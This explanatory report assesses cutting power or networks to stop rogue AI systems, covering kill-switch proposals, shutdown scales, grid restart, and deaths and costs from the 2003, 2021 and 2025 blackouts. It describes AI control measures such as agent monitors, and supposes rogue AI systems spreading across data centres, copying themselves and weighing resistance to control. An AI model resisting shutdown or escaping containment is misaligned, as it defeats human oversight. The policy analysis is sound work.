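# The cost and credibility of cutting power or networks to stop AI systems

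## What does it mean to switch off AI by cutting power or networks?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system runs on machines that need electricity, and it reaches the rest of the world through network connections. A physical off-switch is any way of stopping AI systems by cutting that electricity or those connections, rather than by sending a software command. People mostly discuss it as a last resort against loss of control, a situation in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. But hospitals, payments, food supply and telephones depend on the same electricity and networks.

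Lawmakers in the US and Britain proposed shutdown powers in 2026. In July two US congressmen introduced a bill that would let the US government shut down rogue AI models in an emergency (Scroxton, 2026, *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*). The British MP Alex Sobel proposed a clause under which ministers could receive "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or the AI systems running in them. The campaign group ControlAI circulated the text as *Alex Sobel's amendment*. The British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September, according to Hale's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026).

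The phrase "kill switch" comes from industry. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) defines it as a system that lets an organisation rapidly shut down processes it believes are contributing to a harmful event, and notes that such systems are standard in refineries and chemical plants. A refinery is a single plant with known valves, and AI has no equivalent. In September 2026, Axios reported in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* that no single button or plug can shut AI down, because a company can turn off an individual server but the strongest AI systems run across many computers at once.

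So far, companies have mostly built software controls for stopping AI systems. Axios reported that an AI monitor at OpenAI alerts staff when an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) appears to be doing something dangerous, and that staff must pause the agent unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The software firm MuleSoft has a product that blocks the credentials an agent needs, either for a single request or for a whole company account. A physical off-switch becomes relevant when these controls have failed or nobody trusts them to work.

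### Where AI runs

Frontier AI models, the most capable of the day, run in data centres, which are warehouses of specialised chips that can draw as much power as a city. Epoch AI, in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), estimates that the largest it tracks, Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, had about 1,037 megawatts (MW) of capacity for its computing hardware in November 2026. It puts Colossus 2 in Tennessee at about 946 MW and OpenAI's Abilene site at about 824 MW. The city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. The data centre figures are for capacity and exclude cooling, and a site does not always run at full load.

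The giant sites hold only part of the world's AI computing capacity. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the group's tracker covers 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the total. More than half is therefore outside the tracker, and data centres below about 100 MW are the hardest to find. A building's name also doesn't show whose AI is inside it. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the older Colossus 1 site and Anthropic as its user, so an official who wanted to stop a particular model might have to deal with one company about the building and another about the software.

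Much computing also takes place in cloud regions, which are clusters of data centres in one area where a provider rents computing to many customers. *Regions and Availability Zones*, by Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes 39 regions. Each has at least three zones within 100 kilometres of one another, and each zone has independent power and cooling. Some other providers use "region" to mean a single data centre. AWS customers can spread a program over several zones so that it survives a local power failure, and this would also help an AI system survive a deliberate cut that reached only one zone.

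An AI system needs both electricity and a network connection to serve its users, but cutting them has different effects. Cutting the power stops the chips from computing once any on-site batteries and generators have run down. Cutting the outside connection mainly contains the system. The model keeps running but cannot reach its users, act on other computers or copy itself elsewhere.

### The possible cuts, in order of breadth

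| Cut | What stops | Who else loses service |
|---|---|---|
| One building | Computing at a single site | Other users of that site |
| A set of data centres | Computing at several chosen sites | Other users of those sites |
| A cloud region | All rented computing in one area | Every business or public body that relies on that region |
| A national network | Data traffic in one country | Everyone there who needs a connection |
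| A regional grid | Electricity in part of a country | All households and services in the area |
| A national grid | Electricity in a whole country | The whole population |
| Connectivity worldwide | Data traffic between and within countries | Internet users everywhere |

A narrow cut affects only AI computing, in anything from one building to a set of data centres. Texas law allows something close to this. Senate Bill 6 requires data centres and other large, non-critical consumers to accept power cuts during grid emergencies, as Utility Dive reported. Sites that connect after 31 December 2025 must also install equipment for remote disconnection, which led some in the industry to call the law the "Kill Switch Bill", according to Data Center Frontier's *Texas Senate Bill 6*. However, the law is meant to protect the grid, and the grid operator may instead tell a data centre to switch to its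 own generators, which lets the computing continue.

A broad cut removes power or connectivity from a whole region, country or larger area. The widest version is a global internet shutdown, one of three worldwide options that Vermeer (2025) assessed in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* for the research organisation RAND. Cutting off a cloud region falls between narrow and broad. It affects only data centres, so surrounding towns keep their power, but most of what it shuts down may be unrelated to AI.

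### Matching the cut to the emergency

Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University proposed a scale for such decisions in May 2026. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sorts responses into three classes according to how far they disrupt critical infrastructure:

- Class 0 goes no further than disrupting a single data centre. It includes closer monitoring and the isolation of one system, and a developer can often manage it without outside help.
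- Class 1 places serious restrictions on infrastructure. Authorities might shut down groups of computers or entire cloud regions, or break up networks.
- Class 2 is the widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, including electricity. Gruetzemacher expects it to affect billions of people through disrupted medical care, food and water, and reserves it for the point at which humanity is about to lose power over its own future.

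On this scale, switching off one building is Class 0. Switching off a set of data centres, a cloud region or a national network is Class 1, and switching off a regional or national grid is Class 2. Cutting worldwide connectivity is harder to classify, because Gruetzemacher lists network shutdown under Class 1 but the separation of infrastructure across borders under Class 2. He concedes that the boundaries are grey. He also ranks power shutdowns above network shutdowns for collateral damage, so a blackout in one region could do more harm than a wider network outage.

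Gruetzemacher proposes that the threshold for using a class of measure should be "roughly proportional to the damage" that the measure itself would cause. If closing a cloud region for a day would cost $1 billion, to take an invented figure, officials should consider it only for an incident with stakes of about that size or larger. Parts of the paper describe the threshold as a level of damage that an incident reaches. Taken literally, this means officials would have to wait until the AI had already done as much harm as the shutdown would, which makes little sense for an incident that is still growing. It is better to compare the harm a cut would avert with the harm it would cause. Gruetzemacher's condition for Class 2, that the threat must exceed the near-certain cost of the shutdown, suggests the same comparison. On either reading, officials need an estimate of the damage each cut would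 cause before they can apply the rule.

That estimate depends heavily on how long the cut lasts. Gruetzemacher separates containment, which halts the incident, from what he calls threat neutralisation, which removes the AI system permanently. If engineers restore power or connections before the system is removed, the danger returns almost in full. Repair crews end an ordinary outage as soon as they can, but this cut would have to stay in place during the search for surviving copies, and the damage from the cut would mount in the meantime.

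Some of these decisions could be automatic. For accidents, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to follow, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers that trip at a preset level and reset quickly, like those stock exchanges use to halt trading. Against a system that actively resists control, he prefers deliberate escalation, with each step needing approval from a higher authority. He considers automatic triggers generally unsuitable for Class 2 because a false alarm would be so destructive, so a person would nearly always have to order those cuts.

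It is debatable how often the middle of the scale would be useful. Gruetzemacher thinks it unlikely that an emergency would ever require closing just two or three data centres, because an AI system that has spread beyond one has probably spread widely. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, see the strongest case for a power cut in a middle range, where a moderately dangerous system runs on hardware that people can identify. The two views conflict if that hardware is scattered over a dozen sites, but not if it is in one building. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, also describe a middle band, which they call bounded loss of control, where incidents do great damage and are difficult but possible to contain. Events below this band are fairly easy to contain, and above it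 is human extinction, when a shutdown would not help.

### Blackouts, load shedding and black start

Engineers count undelivered electricity in megawatt-hours (MWh). One megawatt-hour is one million watts supplied for one hour. It would last the average American household about 34 days, based on the monthly purchases of about 899 kilowatt-hours reported in the US Energy Information Administration's *How much electricity does an American home use?* At full capacity, the computing hardware at New Carlisle would use about 1,037 MWh every hour, enough to supply about 1,150 such households for a month.

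A blackout is a complete loss of electricity over a wide area. At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the power systems of continental Spain and Portugal failed entirely. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, ranks this as Europe's most severe blackout in more than 20 years. European law uses the term more broadly, with a "blackout state" that also covers the shutdown of only part of a transmission system, according to the summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

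Load shedding is the deliberate disconnection of some customers so that the rest of the grid keeps working. During a severe freeze in February 2021, the Texas grid operator ordered 20,000 MW of load shedding to prevent a collapse, the largest manual load shedding in US history. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days, according to the US energy regulator FERC (2021). The Texas grid kept running throughout, although newspapers and FERC itself often call load shedding "rolling blackouts". A government that wanted to stop AI systems by cutting a region's power could likewise, at least in principle, disconnect most customers and keep some lines live.

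The three largest AI data centres together have about 2,800 MW of computing capacity, about 14% of the load the Texas operator disconnected. Epoch AI estimates that all AI computing worldwide draws tens of thousands of MW, about as much as New York state uses. AI is a modest share of the load on any large grid, so a broad cut would mostly disrupt other users.

Restarting a grid that has lost all power requires a black start, because most power stations need outside electricity to start up. A few can start by themselves. *Terms and definitions for use in the Alberta Reliability Standards*, from AESO, the grid operator of the Canadian province, uses the term "blackstart resource" only for units that can do so and then energise a dead line. Operators use such stations, or supply from a neighbouring grid, to power small separate sections of the grid, called islands, which they enlarge and join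 together. In 2025 Spain and Portugal relied on hydroelectric plants and on links to France and Morocco, according to *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain*, from ACER, the EU's agency for energy regulators. Some first attempts failed. By 15:30 Spain had eight islands running, Power Peak Digest reported, and operators had restored the whole transmission system in Portugal by 00:22 and in Spain by 04:00 the next morning, about fifteen and a half hours after the collapse.

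The stations that a black start depends on can break down. More than 150 American units designated for the purpose, with about 19,000 MW of capacity, suffered outages during a winter storm in December 2022, according to *Blackstart Resource Availability and Readiness in the Eastern and Western Interconnections* (2025), a study by NERC, which oversees grid reliability in North America. No blackout followed, so the units weren't needed, but anyone who deliberately shut down a national grid in cold weather would be relying on such units to restart it.

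### Would it work, what would it cost, and would anyone order it?

Debates about kill switches tend to confuse whether a cut would work with how much damage it would do. Whether it would work depends on engineering and on finding the right machines. Colgan and colleagues give two reasons for doubt: officials may not know where an AI system is running, and on-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent events that severed their grid connection. A blackout harms hospital patients whether or not it stops the AI, so even a perfectly effective switch could be too harmful to use.

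Whether anyone would order a cut depends on law and politics as well as cost. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut power to a rogue AI system quickly. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, finds it unclear who would order a shutdown, what would be switched off and when that would be justified. This report covers the cost of a cut and the willingness to order one, and discusses engineering only where it affects either.

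An off-switch is credible if its holders are able and willing to use it, and if others believe they would. A grid operator who can remotely cut a data centre's electricity may have no authority to do so against a dangerous AI system, or may fear the consequences too much to try. Belief matters because a threat can influence behaviour only if someone takes it seriously, and Gruetzemacher extends the point to AI systems that might weigh the risks of resisting human control. Credibility therefore depends on the harm a shutdown would cause, since an official who expects it to kill people will hesitate to order it, and others can see that.

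## What did the blackouts of 2003, 2021 and 2025 cost in lives and money?

Three large blackouts give some idea of how a broad power cut meant to stop an AI system would affect the people who depend on the same grid. They struck the northeastern United States and Ontario in August 2003, Texas in February 2021, and Spain and Portugal in April 2025. The Texas operator deliberately disconnected customers to save the grid, while the other two blackouts were accidental. The comparison still holds because a patient on an oxygen machine is in the same danger whether the power fails by accident or a government cuts it.

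### Official counts and excess deaths

Governments usually count disaster deaths case by case. For the 2021 blackout, the Texas health department counted a death only if a medical examiner or coroner had indicated that the freeze played a role, according to HPPR's *Texas has an official death count from the 2021 blackout* (2022). This method misses many deaths, because death certificates give medical causes and often leave out whether the power was on. Ariel Karlinsky, an economist who specialises in excess mortality, told HPPR that some coroners' records list only "heart attack", though a life-support machine losing power could have caused it.

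Counting excess deaths avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the cause of each death. Researchers fit a statistical model to several years of death records from before the event and use it to estimate how many deaths to expect each day or week, allowing for the season and for slow changes such as an ageing population. The excess is actual deaths minus expected deaths. Spain's mortality monitoring system, for example, recorded 3,630 deaths in the three days from 28 April 2025. García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, calculated that 3,483 were expected, an excess of 147.

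The weak point of the estimate is the expected number of deaths, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the blackout. García-García and colleagues put it between 3,300 and 3,665, so the excess could be as high as 330 or as low as −35, slightly fewer deaths than normal. This kind of uncertainty can hide the deaths from a small disaster. BuzzFeed News (2021), which published the data and code behind its analysis of the Texas freeze, tried a similar analysis on Hurricane Harvey, which killed just over 100 people in Texas in 2017, and found no clear excess. It did find about 961 excess deaths in the six weeks after Hurricane Maria, which cut off Puerto Rico's power for long periods the same year.

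Some excess deaths in a blackout may be of very frail people who would have died a few days later anyway. Epidemiologists call this mortality displacement, or harvesting, and its usual sign is a dip below the expected number of deaths soon after the spike. If all the victims would have died within days, the blackout shortened their lives very little, however many died. Researchers test for displacement by examining a longer period, but random variation in deaths on the added days can hide a real excess.

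### The Northeast, August 2003

The blackout began shortly after 4 pm on 14 August 2003. It cut off 61,800 MW of demand and affected about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario, according to the final report of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004), *August 14, 2003 Blackout in the United States and Canada*. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. New York City lost power at about 4:10 pm, on a day when temperatures were above 90°F (32°C). Some neighbourhoods had power again by early the next morning and the whole city had it by that evening, according to the NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health*.

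The official report at the time put the death toll of the 2003 blackout at six, according to the statistician Thomas Lumley (2012) in *Counting deaths from power outages*. Most died from carbon monoxide poisoning, a danger when people burn fuel indoors for light, heat or power. Anderson and Bell later estimated in *Lights Out* that about 90 more people than expected had died in New York City alone. They compared deaths on the blackout days with the number expected from a model of the city's daily deaths from 1987 to 2005, which allowed for the weather, the day of the week, the season and long-term trends. Accidental deaths rose by 122% (95% confidence interval 28% to 287%) and deaths from disease by 25% (12% to 41%).

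Disease caused most of the extra deaths, even though accidental deaths rose by a larger percentage, because far more people die of disease on an ordinary day. Total deaths rose by 28%, and the three percentages together imply that about 80 of the 90 extra deaths were from disease. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas*, a review of research on disasters in cities, lists some suggested explanations. Lifts and subways had stopped, so frail people had to climb stairs and walk. Ambulances took longer to arrive, pharmacies were shut, and people may have been exposed to more heat and air pollution. People aged 65 to 74 were the worst affected.

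Anderson and Bell's adjustment for weather removes the deaths that a hot day normally causes in New York. It can't remove the effect of heat on people whose air conditioning has failed, because the model was fitted to days when the power was on. That is reasonable for estimating the blackout's effect, but the same blackout in October would probably have killed fewer people. The blackout does not seem to have just brought deaths forward by a few days, because mortality in the city stayed slightly above normal for the rest of August instead of dipping.

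No comparable estimate exists for the other 40 million or so people affected. Applying New York's rate to all 50 million would give more than 500 deaths, but this figure is very rough because few of the other places had as many high-rise flats or depended as much on a subway.

Estimates of the cost to the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion. The upper end matches a calculation that ICF Consulting made soon after the event, in three steps:

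- ICF estimated how much electricity customers had gone without. It had only a few public announcements to go on, so it assumed a recovery path: the full 61,800 MW missing for four hours, half of that for the next ten, and so on for three days. The total comes to about 919,000 MWh.
- It took the retail price of electricity in the region the previous August, which was $93 per MWh.
- It assumed that customers valued the missing electricity at 80 to 120 times that price. Multiplying the three numbers gives $6.8 billion to $10.3 billion.

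The multiplier affects the estimate most, and it comes largely from an analysis of New York City's 1977 blackout. That analysis put the cost at $4.11 for each kilowatt-hour not delivered, about 120 times the retail price at the time. Only $0.66 was direct cost, such as spoiled goods and lost production and wages. The other $3.45 was the secondary effect on the rest of the economy, which is much harder to measure. If ICF had used the direct cost alone, its estimate for 2003 would have been about $1.7 billion. ICF also presented its result as a cost to the US economy, but the 61,800 MW includes Ontario's share, so $10 billion is probably too high for the United States.

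Other estimates add up separate losses. ELCON's *The Economic Impacts of the August 2003 Blackout* (2004), a comparison by an association of large electricity users, describes one by the consultancy Anderson Economic Group. Its central estimate was $6.4 billion, made up of $4.2 billion in lost income for workers and investors, $1 billion to $2 billion in costs to electricity companies, up to $940 million in lost or spoiled goods, and a small amount for overtime and emergency services. The US Department of Energy's figure was about $6 billion. ELCON also cites a survey by the Ohio Manufacturers' Association, which found that plants in the state stayed shut for 36 hours on average and put the direct cost to about 12,300 manufacturers at $1.08 billion, or nearly $88,000 each. That is consistent with a total of several billion dollars across the whole blackout.

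About $6 billion seems the most reasonable estimate of the 2003 blackout's cost, since quite different methods give similar results. That was roughly 0.05% of a year's US output. OODA Loop (2003) reported that Mark Zandi, then chief economist at Economy.com, compared blackouts to snowstorms, which are a nuisance but have too small an effect to measure in annual statistics. The effect was easier to see in Canada, where nearly half the economy is in Ontario. The task force reported that Canadian output fell by 0.7% in August and that workers lost a net 18.9 million hours.

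### Texas, February 2021

Texas lost power in far more dangerous weather. On the night of 14 February 2021, temperatures across much of the state fell below 10°F (−12°C), and demand for electricity surged while power stations, gas supplies and wind turbines were failing. The outages lasted from 15 to 18 February across most of the state, according to *Winter Storm Uri 2021* (Donald, 2021).

Estimates of how many people lost power in Texas in 2021 range from 4.5 million to about 20 million. Golding, Kumar and Mertens count nearly 4 million customers, representing more than 11 million people, in *Cost of Texas' 2021 deep freeze justifies weatherization*, an analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. A customer here is an account with an electricity company, which often serves a whole household. FERC's figure of 4.5 million people, given earlier, is closer to the number of accounts. In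 a survey by the University of Houston's Hobby School of Public Affairs, more than two-thirds of respondents said they had lost power at some point, for an average of 42 hours. That share would be about 20 million Texans.

The state's final count was 246 deaths between 11 February and 4 June. Svitek (2022) reported that officials classed 148 of them as direct, 92 as indirect and six as possible. Insurance Journal (2022) gave the causes:

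| Cause | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Extreme cold (hypothermia) | 161 |
| Worsening of an existing illness, for example through loss of dialysis or oxygen | 25 |
| Dangerous roads | 22 |
| Carbon monoxide poisoning | 19 |
| Fire | 10 |
| Falls | 9 |

Estimates of excess deaths are about three times as high. BuzzFeed News fitted its model to weekly deaths from 2015 to 2019 and subtracted deaths attributed to COVID-19 on death certificates. It estimated 702 excess deaths in the week ending 20 February, with a range of 426 to 978. Deaths from cardiovascular disease rose sharply that week, and a coroner could easily fail to connect such deaths with a power failure. Karlinsky, who had advised BuzzFeed News, later estimated 814 excess deaths but told Texas lawmakers that his number was "very, very preliminary" (KUT, 2022).

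The health department defended its lower number by saying that excess deaths are a statistical exercise, while it had published a count. That is true, but even the bottom of BuzzFeed's range is well above 246, and the state had almost four months to find deaths while BuzzFeed examined one week. The official number is almost certainly too low. The 702 figure is less certain, because it would include any COVID-19 deaths that doctors missed. Karlinsky checked for this and found that excess deaths and COVID-19 deaths had moved together in the weeks before the storm and diverged only when it arrived. Nobody seems to have tested whether some of the people who died in Texas would have died soon anyway.

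The best evidence for how many of the Texas deaths were due to the outage rather than the cold comes from places that had the storm but kept their power. BuzzFeed News compared Texas with Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Oklahoma, which the storm also hit, and found no similar spike in deaths there. Karlinsky concluded that the power failure probably caused most of the excess deaths in Texas. However, these states have far fewer people than Texas, so a similar rise might not stand out. In Oklahoma, which has about 4 million people, a rise as steep as the one in Texas would have meant only about 100 extra deaths.

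A comparison within Texas gives a similar result. Of 1,174 nursing homes, 231 reported losing power or water during the storm. *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* compares the change in mortality at these homes with the change at the others. It associates the loss of power or water with a mortality rate 0.13% higher (95% confidence interval 0.03% to 0.23%), which appears to mean about 13 more deaths for every 10,000 residents. All the homes went through the same storm, but some areas were colder than others. The result also doesn't separate the effect of losing power from that of losing water.

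However, the 702 deaths cannot be divided neatly between the weather and the outage. Most of the road deaths would have happened without the outage, while most of the carbon monoxide deaths happened because of it. But the largest group died of hypothermia, and many of those deaths required both the cold and the loss of power. HPPR describes an 85-year-old woman in Austin whose record notes that her home had no heat. She would probably have survived the freeze with heating, and a power cut in April would not have given her hypothermia. So if officials were choosing when to cut a region's power, the season could matter as much as the number of people affected.

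Cost estimates for Texas range from about $3 billion to $300 billion, mainly because they measure different things. Golding and colleagues estimated the cost of the outage alone. The grid operator had disconnected an average of about 14,000 MW for 70.5 hours, or about 987,000 MWh. They multiplied this by the value of lost load, which is the estimated cost to customers of each missing megawatt-hour, and got $4.3 billion. ICF's estimate for the 2003 blackout was higher, at $7 billion to $10 billion, almost entirely because it put a higher value on each missing megawatt-hour, since the amount of electricity lost was close to the Texas total.

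Sprintson and Oughton (2026), in *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input–Output Methods*, put the loss of output at $3.24 billion. This is an average over several models of how a shortage in one industry reduces production in the industries that buy from it, and over several ways of measuring the outage. The choice of measurement alone could change a result by up to about half of the average. For one measurement, they assumed that Texas lost about 4 million MWh over two weeks, four times the amount in the Dallas Fed calculation, so the two totals are close partly by luck.

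Both figures leave out most of the damage to property. Early estimates for the freeze and the outage together, which Golding and colleagues also cite, were $80 billion to $130 billion. The Perryman Group's *Preliminary Estimates of Economic Costs of the February 2021 Texas Winter Storm* (2021) reached a similar range, $85.8 billion to $128.7 billion in lost output, by taking early estimates of property damage and applying multipliers for the effects on the rest of the economy over the following years. NOAA's *Nation struck with 20 separate billion-dollar disasters in 2021* gives only $24 billion for the entire winter storm and cold wave, including damage outside Texas. Estimates of insured losses in Texas were $10 billion to $20 billion. The $300 billion figure is the upper limit of the "ultimate economic impact" in a report by the Texas section of the American Society of Civil Engineers,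 according to Texas Public Radio's *Cost of last year's winter storm could reach $300 billion* (2022).

The outage itself probably cost more than $4.3 billion and far less than $80 billion. The lower figure values household electricity at $117.60 per MWh, or about 14 cents for an hour of an average home's use. Few people in a freezing house would accept 14 cents to go without power for an hour. Golding and colleagues also write that the outages led to contaminated water and widespread damage to homes and businesses, which their $4.3 billion excludes. But the cold would have caused some of the property damage even if the power had stayed on, and much of the $80 billion to $130 billion estimate seems to depend on multipliers. A government that cut the power in mild weather should expect a cost nearer the bottom of the range.

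None of these calculations includes a monetary value for the deaths. US government agencies commonly value preventing one death at around $10 million. At that rate, 702 deaths would add about $7 billion, more than the Dallas Fed estimate.

### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

The Iberian blackout affected the most people, more than 50 million, but did the least harm per person. It lasted about ten hours, although some areas regained power within five hours and others waited until the next morning. The weather was mild, so homes without heating or air conditioning were uncomfortable at worst.

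Authorities reported eight deaths from the 2025 Iberian blackout, seven in Spain and one in Portugal, while Spanish media counted ten. Carbon monoxide poisoning and fires caused four of the eight. In *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026) looked for additional deaths. They modeled daily deaths by age, sex and region since 2010, leaving out the weeks with the most COVID-19 deaths and adjusting for temperature, public holidays, day of the week and season. They tried three versions of the model and chose the one that best predicted each week of early 2025 from the weeks before it.

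| Period | Excess deaths in Spain (95% interval) | Excess deaths in Portugal (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the blackout | 14 (−59 to 80) | −32 (−71 to 4) |
| First three days | 167 (28 to 300) | 6 (−65 to 73) |
| Full week | 72 (−202 to 319) | −19 (−154 to 94) |

Only the three-day result for Spain is clearly above zero. The paper calls it a 2.4% increase, but this looks like an error. The 167 extra deaths would be a 4.8% increase over the 3,483 that García-García and colleagues expected in Spain over those days.

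García-García and colleagues had earlier estimated 147 excess deaths, close to Konstantinoudis and Riou's 167, but they were more cautious because their interval included zero. They also calculated the excess for every three-day period from mid-April to mid-May in six years. Of these 162 periods, eleven had a larger excess than the one that began with the blackout, so a rise of this size is not very unusual. They concluded that it wasn't clear whether the blackout had caused the deaths. Konstantinoudis and Riou criticised them for not testing their model's predictions and for leaving out the pandemic years entirely. Konstantinoudis and Riou's narrower interval is a reason to take the excess more seriously, but the two estimates don't independently confirm each other, because both teams analysed largely the same deaths.

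The teams disagree about which age group had the most excess deaths. Konstantinoudis and Riou found the largest excess among people aged 85 and over (99 deaths, 98 of them among women), while García-García and colleagues found it among those aged 65 to 84 (94 deaths). Konstantinoudis and Riou suggest that home nursing and care homes failed, which would fit deaths among very old women, but this explanation is hard to rely on while the two teams' results differ on age.

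The blackout may only have brought the Spanish deaths forward. The estimate of excess deaths falls from 167 over three days to 72 over the week, which means that about 95 fewer people than expected died in the following four days. Konstantinoudis and Riou consider displacement a plausible reason, and García-García and colleagues also found fewer deaths than expected after 30 April. But displacement should be strongest among the frailest, and the age groups don't fit that pattern well. For people aged 85 and over, the central estimate rose from 99 over three days to 127 over the week, so the later dip came entirely from people under 85. Random variation could explain all of this, since the intervals for the full week are very wide, and Konstantinoudis and Riou acknowledge that the extra days add noise. The blackout probably killed more people in Spain than the seven on the official list, perhaps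 over a hundred, but nobody can say how much longer most of them would have lived.

Portugal had no detectable excess deaths overall, but it had a small excess among men under 65 (25 deaths over three days), which may reflect accidents or chance. The difference between the countries might come from the length of the outage, the frailty of the population or the backup power in care homes. Local records of when the power returned aren't detailed enough to test whether the length of the outage mattered.

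Estimates of the economic cost range from about €200 million to €4.5 billion. Spain produces roughly €4.4 billion on an average day, so the highest estimate is about what the country would lose if all work stopped for a full day and none of it was made up later. That is too pessimistic, because the blackout began after a morning's work and was mostly over by the next day. The lowest estimate, about 5% of a day's output, makes sense only if people later in the week did nearly everything they couldn't do on the Monday, such as buying clothes or running a production line.

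Most of a gap this wide can come from how much postponed activity an estimate counts as lost and which kinds of loss it includes. Sprintson and Oughton cite research showing that simple economic models overstate losses, in some cases by 41% and in others by nearly 70%, because they leave out people's ability to catch up later or use substitutes. An estimate might cover only lost sales and production, or it might also include spoiled food, damaged equipment, stranded travellers' time and the knock-on effects on other businesses. In the 1977 New York figures, adding indirect costs made the total six times as large. The Iberian blackout probably cost well under €4.5 billion, but the low estimate may leave out real losses.

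### Deaths per million and cost per person

| | Northeast, 2003 | Texas, 2021 | Spain and Portugal, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without power | 50 million | 11 million | About 55 million |
| Average time without power | About 15 hours (up to a day or so in New York City) | 42 hours | About 10 hours |
| Weather | Hot | Severe freeze | Mild |
| Excess deaths per million people | 11 (New York City only) | 64 | 4 in Spain, none detectable in Portugal |
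| Cost per person per day without power | $160–400 | $170–220 for the outage alone, $4,200–6,800 with all storm damage | €10–200 |

These rates are approximate, and the costs are not adjusted for inflation. The Texas death rate is BuzzFeed's figure of 702 deaths divided by the Dallas Fed's count of 11 million people without power. If 20 million people lost power, as the Houston survey suggests, the rate falls to 35 per million. The 15 hours for 2003 come from ICF's assumed pace of recovery. The 2003 cost covers only the United States, assuming about 10 million of the 50 million people affected were in Ontario.

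The death rate in Texas was about six times New York's and more than 15 times Spain's, partly because Texans were without power for longer. Dividing by the length of the outage gives about 10 deaths per million people per day in New York, 9 in Spain and 37 in Texas. The rates for New York and Spain are then similar, although the Spanish figure could be anywhere from 1 to 16. The Texas rate is still much higher, and the cold is the obvious explanation. Three events are too few to separate the effects of cold and outage length properly, because the longest outage also came in the worst weather. There is also no reason to think that deaths rise in proportion to time, since a person with a charged oxygen machine may be safe for the first few hours and in danger after that.

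The costs per person vary less once property damage is set aside. Even the low estimate for the 2003 blackout, about $100 for each American affected, is nearly a full day of US economic output per person (about $108 at the time), although the power was out for only about 15 hours on average. The losses could be this large because they continued after the power returned. The average Ohio factory in the survey stayed shut for 36 hours. In Texas, most of the cost was storm damage and its knock-on effects, which a deliberate cut in mild weather would largely avoid.

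## How is the cost of an hour without power calculated?

Several of the cost estimates for the 2003 and 2021 blackouts multiplied the missing electricity by the value of lost load (VOLL), the cost to customers of each megawatt-hour not supplied. Officials could estimate the cost of a deliberate cut the same way before ordering it. VOLL is far higher than the price of electricity. A restaurant without power for an evening loses that evening's sales and perhaps the food in its freezers, while the electricity would have cost a few dollars.

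The value of lost load (VOLL) also depends on when the power is cut. London Economics International's *Estimating the Value of Lost Load* (2013), a briefing paper for the Texas grid operator ERCOT, distinguishes the average VOLL over a period such as a year from the marginal VOLL, the value of the next unit of missing power. The marginal VOLL is usually higher than the average at peak demand, so an average figure would understate the cost of a cut then.

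### Surveys, output and spending on backup

Most recent estimates come from surveys. Households say what they would pay to avoid a particular outage, because much of what they lose is convenience, which has no market price. Businesses estimate their losses directly by adding up the sales and production they could not make up later, overtime, restart costs and damaged materials, then subtracting savings such as unpaid wages. Both groups are describing an outage that hasn't happened to them, so their answers may be inaccurate, and a firm may have little idea what a day without power would cost. Some people also refuse every price in protest because they think the electricity company should pay.

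The best-known American tool of this kind is the Interruption Cost Estimate (ICE) Calculator, a public website run by Berkeley Lab, a US government laboratory. Its first version relied on surveys from 1989 to 2012. *ICE Calculator 2.0* (Larsen, 2025) reports critics' objections that many of these were over 25 years old, did not represent the whole country and included little data on outages longer than 12 hours. The lab therefore ran new surveys between December 2022 and June 2025. *ICE Calculator 2* (Larsen, Carney and Eto, 2026) reports usable answers from 4,156 households and 5,287 businesses and other organisations.

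A cheaper method divides economic output by electricity used. If a region produces $1 billion of goods and services a day and uses 200,000 MWh, each megawatt-hour supports $5,000 of output. This method needs only public statistics, but it assumes that every hour without power costs the same, regardless of the time of day or how long the outage lasts. It also leaves out knock-on losses. London Economics International considers it likely to underestimate the cost of short outages.

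Economists can also look at what people spend on backup power. A firm that pays $10,000 a year for a generator, and expects it to cover ten hours of outages a year, must value an hour of power at $1,000 or more. This method uses real spending, but economists can learn little from it about people who buy nothing. In the surveys by Larsen and colleagues, only 17% of households and 14% of businesses had backup generation. The others may be unable to afford it, or may be in places where outages are too rare to justify the expense, but they could still suffer badly in a long blackout.

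### The 2024 Texas survey

The most detailed recent figures for a single grid come from Texas, where regulators wanted a VOLL to judge whether investments in reliability were worth their cost. *Value of Lost Load Study Final Report* (2024) describes a survey that the consultancy Brattle carried out for ERCOT, with questionnaires adapted from Berkeley Lab's. Brattle emailed 88,667 households and 148,729 businesses and offered no payment for taking part. Only 3.4% of the households and 1.2% of the businesses completed it. Just 36 of those businesses were large, so Brattle added 26 responses from large customers of a Texas utility.

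Most respondents considered eight outages, which varied in season, starting time, day of the week and length, from five minutes to three days. Half of the outages came with advance warning. Households said yes or no to a hypothetical backup service at a stated price, and some then saw a second price. Brattle used these answers to infer the average amount households would pay. Businesses listed their costs item by item for the first outage and gave totals for the rest.

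Brattle reweighted the answers to match the state's population and businesses. Reweighting can correct for a shortage of rural firms, for example, but not for any tendency of firms with costly outages to reply more often. That tendency could matter a great deal because about 99% of the businesses did not take part.

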